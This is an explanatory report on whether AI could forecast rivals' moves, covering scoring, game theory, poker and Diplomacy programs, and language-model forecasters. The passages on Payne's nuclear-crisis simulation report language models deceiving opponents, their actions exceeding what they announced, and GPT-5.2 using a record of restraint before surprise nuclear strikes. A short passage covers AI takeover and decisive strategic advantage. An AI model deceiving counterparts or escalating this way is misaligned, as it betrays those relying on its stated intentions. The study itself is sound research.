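# Could an AI forecast its rivals' next moves from global data, and what limits such a system?

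## What forecasting a rival involves

Governments, armies and companies try to predict what their competitors will do. They have long relied on spies, diplomats and market analysts. More recently, some have added forecasting tournaments, in which participants assign probabilities to future events and the organisers later check who came closest. Martin (2026) explains in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* that such organisations must make long-term plans without knowing how the economy will develop or how other states will act, and that those who anticipate events can plan better.

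Artificial intelligence (AI) could change the scale of this work. One central system could process news, shipping records, satellite images and prices from most of the world, and issue fresh forecasts about many rivals every day. Could such a system predict what competing states or companies will do, and would its owner gain a lasting advantage from the predictions? An owner who wants that advantage has to get through four steps:

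1. Collect data that bear on what the rival will do.
2. Forecast, that is, turn the data into accurate probabilities.
3. Act on the forecast, in a way that improves on what the owner would have done without it.
4. Keep the advantage after the rival has noticed and responded.

Even if a firm can predict a rival's conduct accurately, the claim that this gives it a lasting advantage needs separate evidence. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a study of how well large language models (AI systems that generate text) judge new business ventures, argues that accurate expectations allow a firm to position itself well and so turn foresight into "durable competitive advantage". That may be right when the firm is predicting the growth of a market.

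### Two bakeries

Suppose two bakers sell bread on the same street. Some Saturdays, the second baker cuts his price and takes customers from the first. The first baker wants to know on Thursday whether a cut is coming.

Her data can be unrepresentative. Suppose she keeps notes all winter, but her rival holds most of his sales in summer. She may reason faultlessly from the notes and be ready to act, but they cover the wrong months, and a second winter of notes would not help. Benthall (2017) argues in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that better data is not necessarily more data, and that a system that learns correctly from a biased sample can end up predicting worse than before.

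Now give her good notes for the whole year. They show that a large flour delivery often comes before a price cut. One Thursday she sees such a delivery and takes the cut for certain, but he also buys extra flour for weddings, and this is a wedding. She had the data and drew the wrong forecast from them. Something similar happens among professionals. The Good Judgment Project won a tournament that the US government funded from 2010, and Martin reports that its forecasts of world events were more accurate than those of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. (One of the two references for this is to Good Judgment Inc., a company with an interest in the result.)

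Or she forecasts the cut correctly but can't act on it, because she has already printed her prices and cannot afford to match his. Large organisations may also fail to act on forecasts, because the people who make them may hardly speak to the people who decide. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which advises on how governments should prepare for AI of broadly human ability, recommends tying forecasts to particular strategic choices and warns that planning informed by forecasts rarely develops on its own. Such planning probably needs direction from senior leaders.

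Suppose a baker correctly forecasts her rival's Saturday sale, cuts her own price first, and takes the Saturday trade for a month. Then he notices and moves his sales to Wednesday. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a catastrophe, separates the ability to solve technical problems from strategic competence, which it describes as anticipating how others will respond, revising plans, and adapting when the first attempt fails. The baker forecast the Saturday sale but not how her rival would respond once she acted on that forecast.

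### Scoring a forecast

In this report, a forecast is a probability that someone gives to a stated event before the outcome is known. The event must be specific enough for people to settle afterwards whether it happened, as in the Good Judgment Project's question "Will Serbia be officially granted EU candidacy by 31 December 2011?" A statement such as "The rival will become more aggressive" is too vague to settle in this way.

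The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Because the difference is squared, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening. Someone who says 80% can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Someone who exaggerates to 100% or hedges down to 60% can expect a worse score of 0.20.

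A score means little until one compares it with the base rate, which is how often events of that kind happen. Say the first baker has records for fifty weeks and her rival cut his price in ten of them, so the base rate is 20%. If she forecasts 20% every week, she scores 0.16 without using any information about the week ahead. She is also perfectly calibrated, which means that her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. But her forecast is the same every week, so it cannot help her tell a sale week from an ordinary one.

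The flour deliveries can. Suppose a large delivery came before eight of the ten price cuts, and also in four of the forty weeks without a cut. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance of a cut after a large delivery:

P(cut | delivery) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.24 ≈ 67%

In weeks without a delivery, the chance falls to about 5%. If she forecasts 67% in weeks with a delivery and 5% in the others, her score over the same fifty weeks improves from 0.16 to about 0.09.

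For rare events such as wars and surprise attacks, the comparison with the base rate matters even more. If something happens in one case out of a hundred, a forecaster who always says 1% gets a Brier score of about 0.01, which looks superb, but never gives any warning. Scores from different sets of questions are also hard to compare, because some sets are easier than others. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, therefore adjust Brier scores for difficulty when they rank AI systems against superforecasters, people whose measured record is among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments.

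Benthall models any predicting agent with Bayes' theorem and lists four ways it could improve. It can compute the update more exactly, until the computation is perfect. It can compute faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It can start from better prior beliefs, though it has no intelligent way of choosing these without evidence. Or it can get better data, which Benthall argues has no fixed limit, though how hard it is to get depends on the agent's surroundings. He uses this to argue against the idea that an AI could rapidly make itself more intelligent by rewriting its own program. That argument seems incomplete, because real systems may be far from perfect updating and so have plenty of room to improve. It applies better to a central forecasting system, whose owner has to get data from the world, including from a rival who may prefer not to supply it.

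### What there is to predict

How much the data can reveal depends on what the owner wants to predict, and three targets need separating.

Nobody controls a drought, an earthquake or, to a fair approximation, next year's inflation. Such events may be very hard to forecast, but a storm takes the same course whether or not anyone has forecast it. More data and better models keep improving the forecasts.

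A rival's next move may also follow from a plan it has already settled on. A company that has decided to open a factory signs leases, hires engineers and orders machines. An army that has decided to attack moves fuel, blood supplies and bridging equipment. Because the decision has already been made, predicting the move is largely a matter of detecting these preparations. Large-scale data collection should be most useful here, since it may pick up many small traces of a plan even when none is conspicuous. The rival can hide some traces and fake others, but this takes money and effort, and the preparations for a big operation are difficult to hide completely.

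The hardest thing to forecast is a choice the rival has not yet made or can still reverse. If a president has not decided whether to retaliate, no archive or intercepted message contains the answer. A forecaster can estimate a sensible probability from the president's habits, advisers and interests. But the uncertainty comes partly from the president's own indecision as well as the forecaster's ignorance, and the president can take the forecaster's expectations into account when deciding.

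Real questions often mix these. The plan for an invasion may be settled, and preparations may have left traces, while the final order is still undecided. It also matters whether the people who decide have anything to gain by surprising the forecaster. The governments deciding on Serbia's candidacy were not competing against the participants in an American tournament. A good record on such questions is evidence of skill, but it is weaker evidence of skill against an opponent who benefits when the forecast is wrong.

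### Matching pennies

The game of matching pennies is a very simple model of such an opponent. It comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on other people's decisions. Two players each choose heads or tails in secret, then show their coins together. One player, the guesser, wins 1 from her opponent if the coins match and loses 1 to him if they differ.

Suppose the opponent plays heads 60% of the time. A guesser who knows this should say heads in every round. She wins 1 in 60% of rounds and loses 1 in the other 40%, for an average gain of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20 a round. If she says heads in only 60% of rounds, to mirror him, she gains just 0.04. Her knowledge improves the Brier score only slightly, from 0.25 for someone who knows nothing and says 50% to an average of 0.24 for a forecast of 60% heads, yet it lets her gain a fifth of the stake per round on average.

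It is worth that much until he notices that she always says heads. Then he can play tails and win every round. She can answer by switching to tails, he can go back to heads, and so on. Neither has a fixed choice that is safe once the other knows it.

The guesser's opponent can choose heads or tails at random with fixed probabilities, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. If he plays heads with probability q, then saying heads earns the guesser 2q − 1 on average and saying tails earns her 1 − 2q. Both are zero when q is one half, and at any other value one of them is positive. So against an opponent who tosses a fair coin, every method of guessing earns nothing on average, however much data the guesser has and however intelligent she is. Glimpsing the coin after it landed and before he showed it would help her, but that would be spying on a choice already made, not predicting it.

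An unexploitable mixture can be uneven. Suppose the guesser wins 7 when both coins show heads and her other payoffs stay the same. If the opponent plays heads 20% of the time, guessing heads earns her an average of 7 × 0.2 − 0.8 = 0.6, and guessing tails earns her 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. She can forecast tails at 80% in every round, with perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.16, but this accuracy gives her no advantage because both guesses earn the same.

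Real rivals are often easier to exploit than this. People in laboratory experiments randomise badly. They switch between heads and tails too often, and a practised opponent can predict them more than half the time. Even professional tennis players alternate their serves too much. Penalty kickers and goalkeepers in professional football, however, stay close to the mixture that the theory recommends, perhaps because they have so much at stake and so much practice. Governments and companies do not normally randomise their decisions, and their committees, budgets and habits may well make them partly predictable. But a forecaster seldom gets many rounds to find a pattern, and no government has fought a hundred wars under the same leader. Even 60 heads in 100 tosses is weak evidence of a habit, since a fair coin produces at least that many about 3% of the time.

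The game also exaggerates the conflict between rivals, because in its basic version one player's gain is always the other's loss. Rivals sometimes want to be predictable. A shop that promises to match any competitor's price hopes its competitors will believe the promise, and a state that threatens retaliation hopes its rivals will believe the threat. Forecasts based on such commitments should do well, at least when the rival would lose by breaking them.

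### Why secrecy matters

Where the rival does want to surprise the owner, a forecast that reaches him may change what it predicts. Suppose the rival baker learns that she watches his flour deliveries, and he starts taking a large one every Thursday, storing what he does not need. He still cuts his price in one week out of five. A large delivery now comes before every Saturday, whether or not he cuts his price, so it no longer helps her predict a cut. The correct forecast returns to the base rate of 20%. If she does not realise this and still forecasts 67% each week, her average Brier score rises from 0.09 to about 0.38, far worse than if she had ignored the deliveries and always forecast 20%.

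A forecaster's behaviour may reveal what she knows. If a baker cuts her price the day before each of a competitor's sales, he can see that she probably knows about them in advance. A forecast has little value unless the owner of the system acts on it, but each action gives the rival a chance to work out what the owner knows and how. Owners can act on only some forecasts, or save a good source for when the stakes are highest, but either way they lose some of the benefit.

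This also makes such systems hard to evaluate. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an attack at 80%, the government issues a public warning, and no attack follows. The rival may have called off the attack because of the warning, in which case the forecast may have prevented a war, or it may never have been going to attack, in which case the analyst was wrong. The analyst gets the same poor score, 0.64, in both cases.

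### Ordinary and decisive advantage

A strategic advantage is an improvement in what one side can achieve against its rivals. The first baker's extra Saturday trade counts, and so does a week's warning of an invasion. Writers on advanced AI often mean something much larger. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term decisive strategic advantage for a technological lead sufficient, in words that Benthall quotes, "to achieve complete world domination". *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, adds that whether a lead is sufficient depends on the circumstances, since a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient now. It also notes that domination may be much harder than destruction.

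A nuclear-armed state may be able to destroy a rival but unable to dictate to it, because the rival can strike back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage from AI. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue adversaries widely while nuclear deterrence stayed in place. If it had a "strategic monopoly", it would also upset the nuclear balance and leave its rivals subject to its will. Only a strategic monopoly is a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense.

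*Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of a chapter by Bostrom, lists strategizing among six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. It gives the uses of strategizing as "achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition". Planning to overcome opposition requires some estimate of what the opponents will do, so strategizing includes forecasting rivals. But Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. A system that forecasts better than the best human tournament players could be valuable and still fall far below that level.

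Experts disagree about whether AI will give anyone a decisive advantage. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al.) describes one camp that expects the first developer of superintelligent AI to gain such an advantage, and another that expects AI to replace much human work without letting any single actor prevail. Matching pennies suggests that prediction alone would not be enough, since no amount of intelligence gives a player an edge over an opponent who flips a fair coin. A state with a strategic monopoly would have changed the payoffs, for example with a weapon that defeats every possible response. Good forecasts might have helped it get there, but it would then have little need to predict how its rivals would respond.

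## Game programs and simulated crises: predicting an opponent who predicts back

In Arthur Conan Doyle's story "The Final Problem", Sherlock Holmes boards a train from London to Dover, where he hopes to catch a boat to the Continent. His enemy, Professor Moriarty, sees him leave and hires a faster train. Holmes's train stops at Canterbury on the way, so he can get off there or stay on to Dover. Moriarty has to choose which station to search. If they choose the same station, Moriarty will probably kill Holmes.

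The economist Oskar Morgenstern used the story in 1928, and again in 1935, to criticise economic theories in which everyone has perfect foresight. Holmes would like to reach Dover. Moriarty can work this out, so Holmes should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty can work that out too, so Holmes should stay on the train, and so on. Each man has to predict what the other predicts he will do. Being cleverer would only let either man follow the reasoning a few steps further. Morgenstern concluded that the chain could end only when somebody made an arbitrary decision.

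He later found a better answer with the mathematician John von Neumann. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), they gave Moriarty 100 points for catching Holmes at either station. Moriarty loses 50 if he waits at Canterbury while Holmes escapes through Dover, and gets nothing if he goes to Dover while Holmes gets off at Canterbury, because Holmes is still in England. The solution is a mixed strategy, as in matching pennies. Holmes gets off at Canterbury with 60% probability, Moriarty goes to Dover with 60% probability, and they meet 48% of the time. Even if Moriarty knows Holmes's probabilities exactly, he averages 40 points whichever station he chooses.

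This solution assumes that each man knows what every outcome is worth to the other. Real rivals have to find out, largely by watching each other. If they face each other repeatedly, they might learn to predict each other from experience.

### What experience can teach

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, proved that in some games, perfectly rational players never learn to forecast each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. The players are perfectly rational in the sense that each chooses the best plan given a forecast of the other. Each sees the other's past moves, but neither knows exactly what the other stands to win or lose.

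A simplified version of the argument uses a game of matching pennies in which each player's winnings vary by small random amounts that only that player knows, and both players care only about the next round.

1. The guesser forecasts the chance that her opponent will play heads. At one exact value of this forecast, heads and tails would pay her equally well. At any other value one side is better, and she plays it for certain.
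2. The exact value depends on her private winnings, and her forecast will practically never land on it. So she plays one side for certain in nearly every round, and by the same reasoning so does he.
3. If both of them forecast accurately, each knows which side the other is about to play.
4. One of them is then about to lose and could win by switching. A rational player would switch, so at least one of the forecasts must have been wrong.

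Waiting for more data does not help, because the guesser has to show her coin to use her forecast. Her opponent sees it and may change his next move. Her forecast probabilities remain far from the true ones some fraction of the time.

The conclusion of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* applies to players who learn "based solely on their observed actions". But the owner of a central forecasting system would also have evidence of preparations, and perhaps intercepted messages, which the theorem leaves out. The theorem also concerns particular games and assumes rivals far more rational than most governments.

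John Nachbar, another economist, found a related difficulty for players who do know each other's winnings. An example in his *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1996) shows why no forecasting method can work against everybody. An opponent who knows the method and is choosing between left and right can go left whenever it gives left a probability of 50% or less, and right otherwise. The forecast is then wrong by at least one half in every round, so its Brier score can never beat that of someone who always says 50%.

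A forecaster therefore has to assume that some strategies are more plausible than others. Suppose each player has a list of strategies the other might use, and can learn to predict any of them. Suppose too that if a strategy is on one player's list, simple variants of it, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped, are on the other's. Nachbar (1997) proved that in many repeated games, including matching pennies, each player will then choose a strategy that the other had ruled out.

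For any predictable strategy the guesser might follow, some variant of it would beat her in every round. If that variant is on her list, she can learn to recognise it and then stop losing. Her actual strategy must therefore be more flexible than any on the list. Her opponent does not expect such a strategy, because the opponent's list is of the same kind.

*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) gives an example in which each player is sure that the other is tossing a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. Each therefore counts the other's past heads and tails and plays the best reply to the count. Both are wrong, because neither is tossing a coin, and each has in effect assumed that the other is less sophisticated. The result holds even if the players randomise and settle for strategies that are only nearly the best.

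Two companies that buy similar forecasting systems could be in much the same position. Each system might predict every strategy up to a certain complexity, but making the best use of those predictions would require a more complex strategy. If each company treated the other as the simpler player, at least one would be wrong.

These theorems leave room for successful prediction. Nachbar writes only that failure "cannot be ruled out", not that it is certain or even likely. Under his argument, a sophisticated forecaster could still learn the habits of a simple rival. Players who want to coordinate may do much better. Two drivers deciding which side of the road to use, for example, have no reason to outwit each other. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) shows that players need only be able to learn the best play, not every possible strategy, and that this weaker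 condition can hold in an important class of games that includes coordination games.

### Pluribus and Cicero

Designers of game programs have had to deal with opponents who predict back, and two well-known programs did so in nearly opposite ways.

Noam Brown of Facebook and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University described Pluribus in *Science* in 2019. The program played six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which each player holds two hidden cards and may bet any amount. It learned by playing against copies of itself, without any records of human games. During practice, it compared its actions with the alternatives and shifted towards those that would have won more. It developed a basic strategy in eight days on a single 64-core server. In real games, it improved on this strategy by searching ahead from the current position. The search allowed for each player switching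 to a style that folded, called or raised more often.

The poker program Pluribus protected itself mainly by balancing its bets. Before betting, it calculated what it would do with every hand it might be holding, so that a large bet could come from either a strong hand or a bluff, and opponents learned little about its cards. It did not try to learn the habits of its particular opponents.

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus against a pool of 13 professionals who had each won more than a million dollars at poker. Five of them at a time played against it, for a total of 10,000 hands over 12 days. Every player had a fixed alias, so the professionals could study Pluribus for weaknesses. After a correction for luck, Pluribus won about 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the scale of the stakes). The standard error was about 2.5, so the win was probably real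 but its size is uncertain. No theorem guarantees that this kind of strategy is safe with six players, as one does with two, so the case for Pluribus rests on these results.

Pluribus's approach gives up some profit. A program that modelled its opponents could repeatedly bluff one who folded much too often, but Pluribus would not adjust to him. Still, an owner who could copy the approach would hardly need to forecast rivals. Copying it is difficult because poker has fixed rules and known payoffs, and a computer can play an enormous number of practice hands, while no government can rehearse a real crisis that way.

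A different approach was necessary for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. Promises are not binding, but a player without allies seldom gets far. Researchers at Facebook had found in 2021 that a program could become superhuman at a two-player version just by practising against copies of itself. In the full game, the program's style of play was incompatible with that of programs trained on human games, because they had learned different conventions.

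Meta, as Facebook had by then renamed itself, published Cicero in *Science* in 2022. Cicero began with a model of human habits, trained on records of about 125,000 online games. It then adjusted those habits for self-interest. In simplified form, the predicted probability of a move *a* was

P(a) ∝ H(a) × exp(V(a) / λ)

where H(a) is how often people make the move in such a position, V(a) is how much the player can expect to gain by it, and λ controls the balance between the two. Suppose that people usually hold their position 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time, but an attack is worth one point more. If λ is 10, the predicted chance of an attack is about 22%, close to the human habit. If λ is 1 it rises to about 40%, and if λ is 0.25 it rises to about 93%.

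Cicero predicted what all the players would do, partly from what they had written to one another, and revised these predictions until they were reasonably consistent. It then chose its own orders in response. A language model wrote messages to fit the plan, and other programs filtered out messages that were nonsensical or strategically harmful.

Meta entered Cicero anonymously in 40 games of an online league, against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double the 12.4% average of its opponents, and it finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. This is good evidence that modelling opponents can help in a game where alliances matter. But there was a huge record of people playing the same game under the same rules. An intelligence agency trying to predict whether a foreign president will invade has no comparable record.

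In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) ran about two dozen further games between Cicero and human players. Cicero still won consistently, but it was weak at deception and persuasion, so its victories seem to have come mainly from its choice of moves.

More recently, researchers have tested general-purpose language models. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 decisions by such models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In these games, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when they did much worse as a result, and Anthropic's Claude adapted more flexibly. The differences were consistent enough that a rival could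 in principle have learned them.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, then put three language models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) in charge of fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models had to forecast each other every turn, so the study is an unusually direct test of AI systems predicting opponents who are predicting them.

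The two states loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while State Beta has 347 warheads but a much larger army. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit, and were about an alliance under pressure or a rising power challenging a declining one. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and were about a race for minerals, a military standoff, fear of a first strike or a threat to the regime's survival.

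On every turn, each model went through three stages:

1. Reflect: assess the situation, the opponent's honesty and its own ability to predict.
2. Forecast: name the action that the opponent will take next, with high, medium or low confidence.
3. Decide: announce an intended action, and then choose an actual one, which may be different.

Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could wait to see what the other did. They chose from 30 actions, which Payne had placed on a scale from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for an all-out nuclear attack. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the numbers. They also saw what the opponent had announced and done over the previous five turns, along with a longer record of any serious deception.

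Claude's forecasts missed the opponent's action by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Payne reports these figures for the games without deadlines in his main text, but for the whole tournament in an appendix table. The table is probably right, because its sample sizes add up to about 650 forecasts, close to the 658 that two forecasts a turn would produce over the tournament's 329 turns.

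These scores are hard to judge. Conventional military and diplomatic actions are crowded between 3 and 100 points, while nuclear actions are spaced widely above that. An error of 97 points could therefore mean expecting a formal protest and getting an all-out conventional war, but near the top of the scale it would be less than one step. A more intuitive measure is the share of forecasts that came within 50 points of the action, which was 66% for Claude, 59% for GPT-5.2 and 51% for Gemini. But Payne does not compare the models with a simple rule, such as predicting that the opponent will repeat its last action. The models also gave no numerical probabilities, so nobody can calculate their Brier scores or calibration.

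Deception caused some of the errors. Claude's low-level actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. At the middle level, which included the first use of nuclear weapons, its actions went beyond its announcements 70% of the time. Opponents could see this pattern in the record but failed to adapt to it. Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, says they were usually one step behind.

Accurate forecasts did not guarantee good results either. GPT-5.2 was nearly as accurate as Claude, but it lost all four of its matches against other models in the games without deadlines. It often described the danger correctly in its written reasoning but then chose a restrained action. In terms of the four steps from data to lasting advantage, it forecast tolerably well but failed to act on the forecast.

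### The deadline effect

With a deadline, GPT-5.2 won six games out of eight, so its win rate went from 0% to 75%. Claude's fell from 100% to 33%. GPT-5.2 would typically hold back for most of the game, and its rivals came to expect this. Then, with time running out and defeat likely, it made a sudden nuclear move. In four cases that Payne describes, the rival's forecast was far too low:

| Scenario and turn | Rival's forecast | GPT-5.2's choice | Error in points |
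|---|---|---|---|
| Mineral race, turn 15 of 15 | Claude: major conventional operations (80) | Limited nuclear use (450) | 370 |
| Standoff, turn 11 of 12 | Claude: nuclear demonstration (250) | Strategic nuclear threat (850) | 600 |
| Regime survival, turn 19 of 20 | Gemini: maximum conventional effort (100) | Expanded nuclear campaign (725) | 625 |
| First strike, turn 5 of 15 | Gemini: nuclear threat (350) | Final nuclear warning (950) | 600 |

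In the standoff, Claude was close to total victory on the second-to-last turn. It wrote that GPT-5.2 had made nuclear threats without following through, which suggested limits on GPT-5.2's willingness to use nuclear weapons. It also wrote that desperation might override those limits. Claude still forecast only a nuclear demonstration, such as a test explosion, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won.

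Gemini made a similar mistake in the regime-survival game. GPT-5.2 had built a record of restraint over 18 turns, including turn 18, when it announced a nuclear threat but ordered only a conventional attack. Gemini predicted another conventional move because it judged that its own nuclear superiority would deter GPT-5.2.

The record of past behaviour was accurate in both games, but it came from turns when GPT-5.2 could still wait without losing. Near the deadline, it no longer could. Both players knew the deadline, so a forecaster who asked what GPT-5.2 stood to lose might have expected its behaviour to change. Collecting more examples of its earlier restraint would probably have made the forecast worse.

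It is less clear whether GPT-5.2 planned this. Payne writes that it "weaponized" its reputation, but he allows that the pattern may have emerged from how it responded to deadlines. An opponent would have been surprised in either case. Games between copies of the same model suggest that even close similarity does little to prevent surprise. When Claude played itself, one copy was nearly beaten by turn 5. Two turns later it threatened a strategic nuclear strike, while the other copy chose a much weaker threat and lost.

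### How far to trust the study

The jump from 0% to 75% is based on twelve games. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen among them at random, there would be about a 3% chance that none fell in the four games without a deadline, so pure luck is fairly unlikely. But the two groups of games also differed in other ways. GPT-5.2 played Claude, the strongest player in games without a deadline, in three of those four games and in three of the eight with a deadline. This can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.2 lost all three games against Claude without a deadline and won all three with one.

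A bigger problem is that Payne did not run the same crisis with and without a deadline. The games with deadlines had different stories, and some of those stories pushed the models towards nuclear war. In the first-strike scenario, he told both sides that whoever attacked first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. GPT-5.2 launched its surprise attack there on turn 5 of 15, so the story may well have mattered more than the deadline. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two, though he thinks the consistency of each model's behaviour points to the deadlines.

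The scoring also rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that got far enough ahead won outright. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides ordered an all-out nuclear attack on the same turn. A model that attacked alone could win, whereas a real government would have to expect retaliation. These rules may help explain why 95% of the games included some use of nuclear weapons, and why no model ever chose any of the eight available concessions. The results are weak evidence of how often real leaders would do the same.

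Random accidents also make prediction harder. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with something more extreme, and only that model knew the change was an accident. Two of the tournament's three all-out nuclear attacks were accidents by GPT-5.2, which had chosen 725 in the regime-survival game and 950 in the first-strike game. (Some of Payne's footnotes describe both attacks as GPT-5.2's own choices, but his main text is clear that they were not.) Gemini ordered the third deliberately. Accidents do not fully explain the forecasting errors, however. In the regime-survival game, Gemini's forecast was 625 points away from the action GPT-5.2 chose and 900 away from the one that replaced it.

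The models are also out of date, since all three developers have released newer ones. Payne expected this and called for larger tournaments that would track behaviour from one generation of models to the next. A newer model might be better at noticing that a deadline changes what an opponent will do, but its opponent would probably be newer too.

Leo Keay criticises the abstract scenarios in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the British defence think tank RUSI. He runs language models through more specific crises, including a war over Taiwan in 2030, hundreds of times under varying conditions. He gives the models military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games. In his simulations, nuclear use usually stays limited and tends to begin when one side is about to lose a regional war, well before its survival is at stake. Keay argues that people should use such simulations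 to explore how a crisis might unfold, and should not judge them by whether they predict the outcome.

That is a reasonable use, but it is less helpful to an owner who wants to know what a rival will do next week, because the simulations can show that a surprise is possible but not how likely it is. The most secure finding in Payne's study seems to be the narrower one that a model can behave one way for many turns and very differently when its situation changes. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) concludes from this that testing a model in a single scenario may not be enough.

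### Can a model stand in for a human rival?

Payne's models predicted other models. An owner who wanted to forecast a foreign government's moves might instead ask a language model to play that government and treat the model's choices as predictions. This works only if those choices match the ones the government's leaders would make.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models with American university students in four simulations. Three were about the Middle East, the Arctic, and the US-China dispute over trade and Taiwan, and the fourth was about a wildfire in the United States. Groups of students played countries or organisations. In each round they made one economic, one security and one political decision, choosing from three to six options for each. The researchers gave the models the same briefings and options, and counted how often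 the models' choices matched the students'.

Agreement ranged from 25% for Grok to 54% for Gemini in the first round, and from 16% to 33% in the second. Picking at random from three to six options would match the students' choice 17% to 33% of the time, so the second-round results are hardly better than guessing.

The fall in agreement from the first round to the second may exaggerate how quickly models and people diverge. Agreement was highest in the wildfire simulation, which had only one round and so could not raise the second-round figures. The students also discussed the results of the first round before making their next decisions. The published prompt requests both rounds in a single answer and apparently doesn't include what happened in between, so the model would have had no new events to react to.

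One model decides for all the main actors at once, in the same prompt. It doesn't have to anticipate an opponent's secret choice, and nobody is trying to anticipate its choices. The study therefore measures how well language models imitate students in a classroom exercise, which is different from forecasting what a hostile government will do.

Still, Solopova and colleagues found that the models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability, cooperation and risk reduction, and seldom reasoned in openly adversarial terms. GPT-5.2, which both studies used, usually sounded cautious and diplomatic in their study, but in Payne's it launched surprise nuclear attacks when it was about to lose. The difference is not very surprising, since Payne's rules rewarded escalation and gave each model an enemy. But it means an owner who asks a language model what a rival would do may get an answer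 that depends heavily on how he has described the situation.

Models may also fail to distinguish well enough between rivals. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and failed to capture meaningful differences between opponents. Those models are old, and the ones in Payne's tournament did describe their opponents in quite different terms. Even so, Claude and Gemini had described GPT-5.2 fairly accurately before it attacked them.

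## AI forecasters of world events

Payne's language models forecast a single opponent in an invented crisis. Other AI systems forecast real elections, company results and wars in public competitions, where the organisers score every entrant once the outcomes are known. A central forecasting system would have to do the same kind of work, so the scores are useful evidence on the second of the owner's four steps, turning data into accurate probabilities.

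### From a question to a probability

Most of the leading entrants use ordinary language models, of the kind behind ChatGPT, with added software that searches for information and combines several estimates. One example is Cassi AI's system, which in July 2026 led ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* outlines how the system answers a question, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates by June.

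1. A language model breaks the question into smaller ones, such as how inflation has changed and how the bank's board voted last time, and writes search queries.
2. The system runs the searches and collects up-to-date documents.
3. It discards documents that are irrelevant or too old.
4. Several language models read what remains, and each gives a probability with its reasons.
5. Another language model examines the reasons and produces a final probability.

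For the fourth step, a model needs a method for turning documents into a number. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for people and AI bots, publishes the instructions it gives its own bots. Before answering a yes-or-no question, the bot must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no, and one way it could be yes. Metaculus also tells the bot to give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

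Using several models helps because some of their errors cancel out. If each of n models makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If the models' errors were uncorrelated, averaging ten models would cut the variance to a tenth of a single model's. If the correlation is 0.6, averaging ten only cuts it to 64%, and adding more models can never bring it below 60%. Language models train on much the same text and use the same news, so their errors are probably correlated a good deal. One bot maker in the Metaculus tournaments included xAI's Grok in his group of models because its forecasts correlated less with the others'.

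These systems are fast enough to check things that a person would have to guess. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files. For another, it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

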